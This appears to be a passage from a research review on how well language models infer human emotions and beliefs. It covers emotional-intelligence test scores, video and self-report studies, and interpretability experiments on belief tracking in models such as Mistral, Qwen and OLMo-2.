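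One item begins, "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work." The test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Appraisal theory points to relief, because something bad has ended. Joy is also a response to good news, but it fits better when someone gains something they wanted.

| Test | Task | Basis of the right answers | Models | People |
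|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Name a character's emotion | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Name a character's two emotions | Patterns from theory and data | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Choose the most effective action for a character | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Choose one's own thoughts in an upsetting situation | Theory of helpful and harmful strategies | 86% | 56% |
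| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Choose how to treat an upset colleague or client | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

Only the tests in the top two rows are about what somebody feels. The models led by 18 points on each, and by 26 to 30 points on the tests about what to do or think. The overall average therefore overstates the models' advantage at working out feelings.

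The regulation test also has a problem as a comparison, because people and models did different tasks. People reported what they *would* think after a setback, so someone who admitted to brooding lost points even if they knew that brooding doesn't help. The models only had to pick the correct response.

### How much the scores show

Alfonso is fictional and can't be asked how he felt, so an answer about him counts as right if it agrees with appraisal theory. The theory fits how people evaluate events fairly well. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that for eight of twelve emotions, people's average appraisals correlated with the theory's predictions at above 0.75. Even so, people chose the theory's answer on only 60 per cent of the items in Alfonso's test. Some of the models' lead over people may come from training on psychology textbooks that most people haven't read.

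The human scores also come from older and rather narrow samples, such as 200 Australian undergraduates for Alfonso's test. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests, two of them shortened, to 467 people in Britain and the United States, each of whom took one as the main test. They averaged 62 per cent, which narrows the models' lead to about 19 points.

Three of the five tests have complete item lists online, so the models may have trained on them. But memory is unlikely to explain everything, because the models led by 30 points on the regulation test, whose items are protected by copyright. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) used a teamwork test whose answer key was not public. On a scale from −24 to 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 and 276 applicants for pilot training averaged 14.2. ChatGPT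 and Gemini did about as well as the applicants. However, this test measures judgement in awkward social situations, which depends only partly on reading emotions.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Raters judged that 88 per cent of the new situations did not closely resemble any original, and people found the old and new tests equally hard on average, though individual tests differed a good deal. On the new test of blended emotions, people chose the answer ChatGPT had marked as correct only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the correct answers on the original. The new items may have been harder, or ChatGPT may have got some of its own answers wrong.

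A model with a good average score can still be weak in some areas. In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a Russian test three times. The human average on the test is 100, with a standard deviation of 15. GPT-4 scored between 117 and 128 for understanding emotions and between 103 and 110 for managing them, but only 85 to 88 for using emotions to help with thinking, which includes matching emotions to sensations.

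### Checking the steps in between

A model might choose "relief" for Alfonso because it has inferred what his supervisor's departure means to him, or because of word associations. Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by testing each step from situation to emotion. They collected 1,000 stories from people about events in their own lives. Each person also explained how they had evaluated the event, gave 22 ratings of it and reported the emotions they felt. For 500 of the stories, five outside observers supplied the same information. The researchers then tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

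The stronger models matched or beat human observers on some tasks, but did worse at explaining how the person had evaluated the event and at recognising positive emotions. Models that succeeded at an early step did not reliably succeed at later ones. The result for explanations is less certain than the others because the researchers scored explanations mostly by how much their wording overlapped with human ones, so a good explanation in different words would score badly.

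The most informative experiment used events that the person and an observer had appraised differently. The researchers gave a model the story with the person's explanation, then replaced it with the observer's and checked whether the predicted emotion changed as the human ratings did. A model that reasons from appraisals should respond to this swap. The models that predicted emotions best were not always the most responsive, which suggests that some relied on associations.

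### Feelings that depend on nested beliefs

Alfonso's story does not depend on anyone being mistaken. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AffToM*, test cases in which people know different things. Their benchmark has 1,922 questions on 258 videos, mainly short dramas and clips from films and television. Some questions concern one person's state of mind, while the multi-person questions ask what one character thinks another feels. In one video, a forged medical report comes between a couple:

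1. The wife sees the report and wrongly concludes that her husband is infertile.
2. The husband knows that she has seen it. He works out what she believes and infers that she feels wronged.
3. He later sees her discover the real report.
4. He realises that her belief has changed, and infers that she now feels disbelief and guilt.

The husband's health is the same throughout, so a model that uses only the facts has no basis for predicting that the wife felt wronged. To answer correctly, it has to track the husband's belief about her belief and infer the emotion from that.

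Hu and colleagues tested 22 existing models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and InternVL. GPT-5.5 did best, but scored below 60 per cent on the multi-person questions. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent.

| | One-person questions | Multi-person questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, video only | 72% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5, video and subtitles | 76% | 57% |
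| Qwen3.5-27B, video only | 69% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, video and subtitles | 74% | 52% |
| People | 92% | 85% |

The human scores are rough because they come from five graduate students who split 250 questions between them, with one student answering each question. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so current systems may do better.

### Trouble with video or trouble with emotions

The models might have failed because they couldn't follow the videos. They received 64 still frames per question, about one every six seconds for a video of average length, and in the main test they had no transcript of the dialogue. Adding subtitles raised GPT-5.5's score by about five points on the multi-person questions and four on the others, so missing dialogue explains part of the shortfall.

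GPT-5.5 scores about 20 points lower on the multi-person questions than on the other set, with or without subtitles, while people score only about 8 points lower. Both sets use the same collection of videos, so the videos do not explain why the multi-person questions are so much harder. The models that Tong and colleagues tested were also weaker on second-order beliefs, with no video involved.

The mistakes also suggest that models have trouble working out what people believe. Some questions come in pairs, one about the moment before an event and one about the moment after. When models got only one of the two right, it was more often the later one, and their most common error on the earlier questions was to use information that emerged afterwards. In one clip, a man in a kitchenware aisle puts on a balaclava and picks up a cleaver, and a frightened woman sprays him. Models were asked what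 he thought her opinion of him was *before* she used the spray. He assumed that she saw him as an ordinary shopper. Qwen3.5-27B picked up what happened but answered that he believed she felt threatened, citing the spray as evidence even though she had not yet used it.

Errors like this confirm that a machine's mistakes about beliefs can cause mistakes about emotions, as they do in people. The models also made mistakes about the emotions themselves. On questions about the moment after an event, their most common mistake was to infer feelings that the evidence did not support. A few of these cases are debatable. In one, a concubine tells the Emperor through a door that she is unwell. According to the answer key, he believes her, but Qwen3.5-27B answered that he thinks she feels guilty and is avoiding him, and quoted him asking whether she no longer wants to see him.

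A cleaner test would give models a full written description of each scene. Any remaining errors could not then come from the video.

### What targeted training changed

Hu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on questions of the same type about other videos. They first gave it sample answers, many of which set out clues, then a character's mental state, then a conclusion. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answering correctly, reasoning from the right character's viewpoint and making claims that the video supported. Its accuracy on multi-person questions rose from 37 to 51 per cent, almost level with the much stronger GPT-5.5.

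Most of this gain did not depend on the special rewards for reasoning, since the model reached 47 per cent with rewards only for correct answers in the proper format. The same automated process produced the training and test questions, so the model may partly have learned their style. However, its score on Hi-ToM, a written test of nested beliefs, also rose, by 6.5 points, which suggests that some of what it learned applied without video or questions of the same design.

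### Why the high and low scores are compatible

Alfonso's item states the event and indicates, with the word "unpleasant", how he will evaluate it, so the model only has to infer the emotion from that appraisal. For a multi-person question in AffToM, the model must find the event, identify who saw it, work out what each character believes about the others, and then infer an appraisal and an emotion. Errors accumulate across these steps. A model that got each of five independent steps right 90 per cent of the time would get all five right only 59 per cent of the time.

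The human scores differ for a related reason. Alfonso's test requires people to distinguish similar emotions as a theory defines them, which few people need to do. AffToM requires them to work out who knows what in a family quarrel, which most people have practised all their lives. A model can therefore be better than most people at knowing which emotion follows from an appraisal, but worse at working out what the appraisal is.

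### Cultural differences

What people want and what they consider fair vary between cultures, so the same event may lead to different appraisals. There is little direct evidence on how well language models account for this variation. Schlegel and colleagues used tests from Australia and Switzerland, and the experts behind the teamwork test were Western. Both Schlegel and colleagues and Mittelstädt and colleagues warn that the models may have a Western bias, but neither group measured it. Agreement with Western experts does not establish a bias, because experts elsewhere might have given the same answers.

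The other studies don't settle the matter. GPT-4 beat the Russian average for understanding emotions, which suggests that its knowledge is not limited to English speakers. But Vzorin and colleagues used a translated test that American psychologists had designed. AffToM includes videos in Chinese and English, but Hu and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two languages. Researchers could test this directly by asking people in several countries how they would feel about the same event, then checking whether a model's predictions change to match their answers when they tell it where the person is from.

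## Reading a user's own feelings from words, voice and face

Unlike Alfonso, a chatbot's users are real, so researchers can ask them how they feel. A self-report label is the emotion a person says they felt, and an observer label is the emotion an onlooker says the person seemed to feel. Most large collections of emotional speech and writing contain only observer labels, which are easier to get because anyone can provide them, whereas a self-report has to come from the person who had the feeling. Developers therefore train most emotion-recognition systems on observer labels, and usually score them on observer labels too.

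A good score then means that the system has learned how people come across to others, which may not be how they feel. Suppose the student with the deleted thesis hides her panic and writes a brisk, polite message. Observers would probably label it calm, and a system that also answered "calm" would be marked correct despite being wrong about how she feels.

### How well outsiders label other people's feelings

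In practice, the labels people give their own feelings often differ from the labels observers give them. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the two for simulated customer-service chats and found that agreement averaged only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested both people and language models as observers. They asked 123 American social media users for 729 of their own posts. The authors marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or chose "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post, as did five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues compared the majority verdict of each group with the author's labels, using Cohen's kappa:

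kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because most emotions are absent from most posts. Someone who never marked "grief" would agree with the authors about nearly every post, but would get a kappa of 0. Suppose the authors mark "joy" on 20 posts out of 100, an observer also marks 20, and they have 11 in common. They agree on 82 posts, counting the 71 that neither marked. If each marked 20 posts at random, they would agree on 68 on average. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.44.

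Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. It was higher for anger, love and sadness, which people tend to express openly, and lowest for realisation, relief and approval.

The models did better than people on most emotions, but people who resembled the author did as well or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. The table gives averages across emotions.

| Observers | Share of the authors' labels they found | Share of their own labels that were right |
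|---|---|---|
| Models | 50% | 38% |
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | 29% | 38% |
| People who differed from the author on at least two of these | 24% | 36% |

The models identified more of the authors' emotions, but their labels were no more likely to be right than those of people who resembled the authors. The models also labelled only 0.1 per cent of posts as neutral, while the authors labelled 6.3 per cent that way. A chatbot with this tendency would attribute emotions to users who report none.

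These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. But some posts contain too little evidence for any observer to tell exactly what the writer felt. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki in a single cheerful line and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Nothing in the line distinguishes optimism from several other pleasant feelings.

The comparison may also overstate how well the observers recognised the authors' feelings. Li and colleagues asked authors what each post *expressed*, but people sometimes write cheerful posts when they are miserable, so the observers' agreement with what the authors felt could be even lower.

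### What words and voices carry

Researchers often use two scales instead of choosing from a list of emotions. Valence runs from negative to positive, and activation, also called arousal, runs from calm to excited. Voices tend to reveal more about activation, through features such as speed, loudness and pitch. Words tend to reveal more about valence, because they describe what happened and whether the speaker welcomed it. The student's "ruined everything" is negative however she says it, but the words alone don't show whether she is frantic or numb.

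El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether systems that learn from observer labels can predict self-reports. They trained a voice model and two text models on a collection of podcast recordings with observer labels, then tested them on two other collections that have both kinds of label:

- *MuSE* contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. Speakers rated their feelings immediately after each one.
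- *IEMOCAP* contains acted conversations. The researchers used 2,411 short segments that the speakers had rated later, after watching recordings of themselves.

They scored the predictions with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between predictions and labels, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. A score of 1 means every prediction equals its label, and a score near 0 means no agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low, or vary too much or too little. If three speakers rate themselves 2, 4 and 6 and a system predicts 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is perfect but the CCC is 0.57.

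The table shows results for the voice model, WavLM, and one of the text models, Longformer.

| | Voice: observer labels | Voice: self-reports | Text: observer labels | Text: self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

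When the models predicted observer labels, voice was clearly better for activation in both collections. Text was better for valence in MuSE but not in IEMOCAP.

On MuSE, the voice model's activation score fell from 0.48 on observers' labels to 0.03 on the speakers' own. The human observers did no better, as their activation labels, averaged over each monologue, had a CCC of −0.18 with the speakers' ratings. A system that reproduced the observers' judgements perfectly would therefore have failed too. For valence, the CCC between observers' labels and speakers' ratings was 0.35. The best trained model scored 0.34, as did gpt-oss-20B, an open language model that read the transcripts without extra training for the task.

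The models lost much less on IEMOCAP. Its speakers were acting, which probably made their emotions easier to see and hear. El-Tawil and colleagues put more weight on when the speakers rated themselves. Someone who watches a recording of themselves before rating it can see what an onlooker sees, so their rating is partly an observer label. MuSE is the more relevant test for a chatbot that has to respond to what a user feels now.

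### When the subject matters to the speaker

Predictions of valence were much better when people talked about something important to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B rate the personal significance of each sample from 1 to 5, according to such things as whether the speaker was describing a real event or a hypothetical one. The same model's valence predictions then compared with self-reports as follows:

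| Estimated significance | MuSE | IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 1–2 | Near 0 | About 0.25 |

Appraisal theory would predict this pattern, because a person's account of something important to them contains much of the evidence about how they feel. Remarks about a trivial subject may have little to do with the speaker's mood, which could come from a quarrel that morning. The student's message concerns months of work and a deadline in two days, so its valence should be relatively easy to read.

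The size of the effect is less certain. The same model rated the significance and made the predictions, so it may have given high ratings to the samples it could interpret most easily. Important subjects may also produce more extreme feelings, both good and bad, and a wider spread of labels raises the CCC even if the typical error stays the same. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but very good and very bad experiences would cancel out in that calculation.

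The datasets are also small. MuSE has only 273 monologues to divide among the levels of significance, and El-Tawil and colleagues knew of no other audio collections with self-reports on these scales. They tested open models much weaker than today's leading systems. Better models might extract more from the same words, but they can't recover information that a recording doesn't contain.

### Tests with eyes and films

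Some models can process images, sound and video as well as text, and researchers have given them tests that psychologists designed for people. The best known is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* describes it as a set of 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes. For each one, the test-taker chooses which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. A normal score is 26 to 30.

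*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) compared the model with 51 adults on a test of reading mental states from photographs of eyes. GPT-4o did better than the adults when the photographs were upright, but worse when they were upside down. This may be because the model had already seen the photographs and answer options in its training data, since the photographs came from magazines and the test is widely used. But GPT-4o also has trouble with rotated images in general, so the result does not show that it had memorised the answers.

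The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition is closer to everyday life. It is a fifteen-minute film about four people at a dinner party. The film pauses 45 times for a multiple-choice question, and *Hypermentalizing* gives "What is Betty feeling?" as an example. Each wrong option reflects reading too much into a character's mind, too little, or nothing at all.

In *The next frontier in mindreading?*, Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) gave the film to Gemini 1.5 Pro six times. The model scored between 36 and 40, averaging 38.5, while 1,230 American students averaged 33.2. About 41 per cent of its errors came from reading too much into a character and 46 per cent from reading too little, a pattern that did not differ significantly from the students'. Memorisation is less likely here because only licensed researchers receive the test, and the model could not identify it or list its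 questions.

The score covers intentions and thoughts as well as emotions. *Transfer effects of animal-assisted therapy on socioemotional skills in adult inpatient rehabilitation* reports that the German version has 17 items on emotions, 18 on intentions and 7 on thoughts. Refoua and colleagues do not report a separate score for emotions. They also gave the model picture and sound together, so it may have relied mostly on the dialogue rather than the characters' faces.

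As with Alfonso's test, the right answers are the judgements of test designers and other onlookers, not anyone's self-report, so both tests measure agreement with observers. Even that agreement is far from complete on other material. In a pilot test for *EmoS* (2026), Gemini-3 and Qwen-3-omni-flash both scored below 70 per cent when choosing among six basic emotions and "neutral".

### Why faces can mislead

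In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on facial expressions and argued that faces do not reliably show emotions. People often feel angry without scowling, and they scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. How people express an emotion also varies with the situation and the culture. A person who scowls is still somewhat more likely to be angry, but an observer needs to know what is happening to interpret the scowl.

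*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in live conversation. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with a robot and, after each one, reported what they had felt. A program classified their facial expressions, and a GPT-4 model analysed their words.

The face program matched the self-reports 23.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for random guessing among its six emotions. It classified well over half of the expressions as disgust or anger, although people mostly said they felt happy, calm or attentive. Dragut and colleagues call this a "poker face" effect. People looked serious because they were concentrating on the robot, and the program misclassified their seriousness as hostility. However, the program was fairly simple, so the result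 is weak evidence of how a leading multimodal model would classify the same faces.

Analysis of the words was right 45 per cent of the time. This is better than it sounds, because the model was choosing from more emotions, but always answering "happiness" would have scored 35 per cent, since people reported happiness after 14 of the 40 conversations. The model recognised happiness in 12 of those 14 cases but attention in only one of eight. It also confused the subject of a story with the speaker's present mood. When someone described a past fright that had ended well, the model tended to classify them as upset now.

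The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites the limited reliability of such systems and the imbalance of power between employers and staff, or schools and pupils. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. A university therefore could not use a tutoring program that inferred the student's fear from her webcam video, but the ban would not stop a chatbot from inferring it from the content of her message.

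### What a conversation adds

Unlike an observer judging a single photograph or post, a chatbot can use what the user said earlier, remember previous conversations and ask questions. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a companion app that could do all three. Nineteen people used it for 14 days, in 1,093 sessions. In each session, they described something that had happened to them and rated their feelings on nine-point scales before seeing any response. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same ratings from the description, a profile of the user, an example the user had rated beforehand and a summary of earlier sessions.

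| | Correlation with self-reports | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| Sense of control | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| Activation | 0.24 | 1.7 |

The result for valence is good evidence that a current model can tell from a few sentences roughly how pleasant or unpleasant a user feels. Participants described events in their own lives, and El-Tawil and colleagues also found valence easiest to predict from this kind of material. The numbers are not comparable, because the CCC penalises errors that don't affect an ordinary correlation. Most of the accuracy came from the model's general ability. Even without instructions to reason through the user's appraisals, the same model reached 0.64, while a method that looked up the emotional tone of individual words reached 0.32.

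Activation was again the weak point. Eight of the 19 participants said that the app often recognised the type of feeling but misjudged its strength. One explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." The app converted speech into text and discarded the sound, so Quan and colleagues suggest that tone of voice could help. The MuSE results cast some doubt on this, since a model given recordings of the speakers' voices could not predict the speakers' own ratings of activation either.

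#### Memory and follow-up questions

Memory helped less than one might hope. The error for valence did not reliably decline over the two weeks, even though the app had more information about each person every day. Twelve participants said that it forgot things they had told it, and nine said that their corrections did not last. Old information could also mislead the app, so a chatbot that remembers a user's worries has to detect when they are over. One participant found that the app treated occasional activities mentioned at the start as regular habits.

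Fourteen participants said that follow-up questions helped the app reach an accurate interpretation. The study can't confirm this, because the model made its first estimate before asking any questions. Its second estimate, made after about ten turns of conversation, correlated slightly less well with people's ratings, at 0.61 for valence and 0.18 for activation. But the second task was harder, because the app had by then offered advice and the model had to judge how people felt afterwards. It underestimated their activation by about 1.1 points on average, apparently because it overestimated how much the conversation had calmed them.

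A better test would have users report a feeling at the start, then have a model estimate that feeling before and after asking them one question about it. Both estimates would be compared with the self-report.

Users' impressions are a poor substitute for such a test, because high ratings alone don't show that a system reads people accurately. Participants rated the app's understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but Quan and colleagues found almost no relationship between these ratings and the size of the model's errors. Participants never saw the model's numerical estimates. They felt understood when the app explored their situation and acknowledged their emotions, which it could do without correctly judging how strong a feeling was. However, nearly all the ratings were 5 or higher, which would make a relationship hard to detect.

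#### Users who don't mention their feelings

Most people use a chatbot to get something done and may say nothing about their feelings, unlike users of emotional support apps, who expect to talk about them. For *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 models about tasks they chose themselves, and privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. In one example, a user makes a seemingly routine request for help preparing for a trip, but the private note shows that they are an inexperienced traveller and anxious about going abroad.

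Jin and colleagues then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to infer these notes from the conversations. A language model scored each guess from 1 to 5 for how closely its meaning matched the note, with 2 meaning minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap. The guesses averaged 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for their reactions. The models did worse on reactions even though they could usually see what the user wrote next.

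Users' private notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, but their messages revealed only 450. A chatbot that waits for complaints would therefore miss more than half of the cases.

These scores need some caution because the notes cover goals and opinions as well as feelings, and a sensible guess may not match what a person wrote down. Jin and colleagues also did not ask people to guess the notes, so there is no human score for comparison. Still, the contrast with the companion app indicates that models can estimate valence fairly well when users describe an emotional event, but have much more trouble when users leave their thoughts and feelings out of the conversation.

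A chatbot can ask a user for missing information, but a one-word answer may not reveal much. Participants in *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) chose labels for their emotions and also wrote journal entries or talked to a chatbot. Labels such as "tired" or "hopeful" often covered several feelings, including loneliness, guilt and uncertainty. The labels alone did not show that one person who reported feeling "energetic" and "excited" had just solved a problem after struggling with it. Self-reports are the best available evidence of what someone feels, but a word from a list can leave out the reason, which a chatbot often needs to know in order to help.

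## What happens inside a language model when it tracks beliefs and emotions

A language model's answers often don't show whether it tracked a belief, recalled a similar story or followed word associations, so some researchers examine its internal activity instead.

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to choose the next word. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and directions in this space often correspond to something recognisable, such as how pleasant an event is.

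### Reading information and testing whether the model uses it

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a language model's internal activity. To build one for false beliefs, researchers run the model on many stories, record its activity, and label each story by whether the character is mistaken. The probe learns to predict the labels from the activity. If it also succeeds on new stories, the activity contains that information.

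Even if a probe can read a character's belief from a model's activity, the model may not use that information. A story in which a character "does not see" an event produces different activity from one in which she "sees" it. A probe could rely on this difference even if it had no effect on the model's answer.

To find out whether information inside a model affects its answer, researchers have to change the model's internal activity. They can *patch* it by replacing activity from one text with activity from another, *steer* it by adding a direction, or *ablate* it by removing a component or direction. If the answer changes as predicted, and a random change of the same size doesn't change it, the model probably uses the information.

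### A character's belief and the facts

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used both methods on Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In one of the stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement about what the pitcher contained followed each version. The researchers trained probes on individual attention heads to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

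Probes could decode the truth from many attention heads. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues then steered the model along the directions the probes had found.

| Steering applied to Mistral-7B | False-belief questions right | True-belief questions right | Both versions of a story right |
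|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| In a random direction | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 30% | 96% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 49% | 84% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 66% | 85% | 58% |

The direction for Noor's belief had almost no effect by itself, although a probe could read her belief from it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's much stronger representation of the facts may have outweighed it. The most effective direction combined her belief with its conflict with the facts.

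Steering did not clearly improve a second model, DeepSeek-7B. The combined direction raised its score on false beliefs from 47 to 74 per cent but lowered its score on true beliefs from 73 to 63 per cent. The model got both versions of a story right 38 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent. The intervention made DeepSeek attribute false beliefs more often without making it better at recognising when a character was mistaken.

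### How a model retrieves the right belief

A direction that changes the answer does not explain how the model connects a particular person with a particular belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process in three models, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither knows what the other did. A question asks what Carla believes her container holds. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model finds the answer as follows:

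1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. It stores the marks for Carla and her container alongside the word "coffee", together with a mark for "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, it matches their marks with the stored ones and retrieves "second drink".
4. It uses this mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

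They call each retrieval a lookback. To test the account, they wrote a second story that introduced Carla first and used different drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activity at the final token from this story into the original one.

In a model with 70 billion parameters, copying the activity after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because by that stage the activity contained the answer itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This would be explained if the copied activity represented only "first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer. Stored answers to such stories would not explain this result.

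Another lookback handles what characters can see. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model has to use her action when it answers a question about his belief. The researchers took stories in which the right answer was "unknown", because the character could not see the other's action, and copied in activity from versions in which the character could. In the early layers, copying the activity from the sentence about who could see whom was enough to change the answer, while in the later layers it was enough to copy the activity from the question and answer. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only if they copied both, as expected if the model was matching a mark in the sentence with a mark in the question and answer.

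Prakash and colleagues used only stories on which the models answered correctly, so their account explains correct answers but not errors. The stories also had only two characters and two objects, so a model needed only the labels "first" and "second" to tell them apart.

### Keeping belief apart from reality

A text can state both a belief and the facts, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for where models keep the two colours apart. They studied versions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

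They first found a small set of directions that controls which colour the model answers with, and called it a value slot. When they replaced its contents with those from a text about a red cup, the answer changed from blue to red. But the slot did not distinguish belief from reality. Directions they found using questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the cup's actual colour, with 87 to 95 per cent of their original effect.

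The distinction between belief and reality appeared at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. To test it, they took a small part of the model's activity from a text that stated a belief about a different object in a different colour, and copied it into a question that the model would normally have answered with the cup's real colour. In every case, the model now answered with the colour Anna believed the cup to be. If the copied activity had contained a colour, the answer would have changed to the other object's colour. A separate router selected reality, and neither router could do much of what the other did.

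Removing the routers confirmed that the models use them. Removing the belief router cut OLMo-2's accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the reality router cut its accuracy on reality questions from 100 to 2 per cent. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

Steele and colleagues' study also contains an example of why a probe is not enough. At the word for the colour, a probe on one Qwen model identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the statement about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the slot that controls the answer treats both colours alike, and the choice between them happens elsewhere. A researcher who relied on the probe might have wrongly concluded that the model separates belief from reality at that word.

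The same slot also holds beliefs that the model has to infer. In some stories, Anna and Ben each paint the cup and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99 per cent of cases. When the text stated a belief, adding a sentence about what the character could see rarely changed the answer. A chatbot would need to track both stated and inferred beliefs for the student with the deleted thesis, who says that her files are gone but never says that she is unaware of the thirty days.

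### The same mechanism for photographs and code

None of this establishes that the mechanism is specific to minds. To test this, Sahin and colleagues compared false-belief stories with Zaitchik's outdated photographs and with short computer programs. In the programming language Python, a program can copy a list or give the same list a second name. If the original list then changes, the copy keeps the old values, like Sally's belief or a photograph. The second name refers to the changed list, like the belief of a character who saw the marble move.

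The researchers patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how far the answer shifted. Two largely separate groups of heads affected the answer. The first, in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether a belief, photograph or list had become outdated. The second, mostly in layers 36 to 46, then retrieved the answer. Across heads, the effects for outdated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.87 with those for code.

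For each task, they also took the direction in the model's activity that distinguishes outdated from current cases and used it to steer the model in the other tasks. The table shows how strongly each direction shifted the answers, compared with a direction taken from the task being steered.

| Source of the direction | Effect on belief questions | Effect on photograph questions | Effect on code questions |
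|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Directions derived from photograph questions worked on belief questions at least as well as directions derived from belief questions. Transfer was weaker in the other cases, so the model uses a shared mechanism for the three tasks but doesn't process them identically.

The results are evidence against rote recall, because a model that had memorised Sally-Anne stories would be unlikely to use the same attention heads for Python lists. The model could still be following a template, but the template would have to be abstract enough to cover a person, a photograph and a program.

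They also give no sign of machinery specialised for minds, whereas the human brain is usually thought to have some. As Sahin and colleagues note, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. It is also hard to explain why the stroke patient V.T. did much better on photographs than on beliefs if people rely entirely on one shared mechanism. The Qwen model may have belief-specific circuits too, since finding shared heads does not rule them out.

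A general mechanism isn't necessarily a defect, though whether it is enough to credit a model with mentalising is a separate question. Predicting where Sally will look requires noticing that her information is out of date, and a method that also works for photographs gives the right answer. The method may be less useful when a false belief was never accurate, like the student's belief about her files. None of these experiments tests a case like hers.

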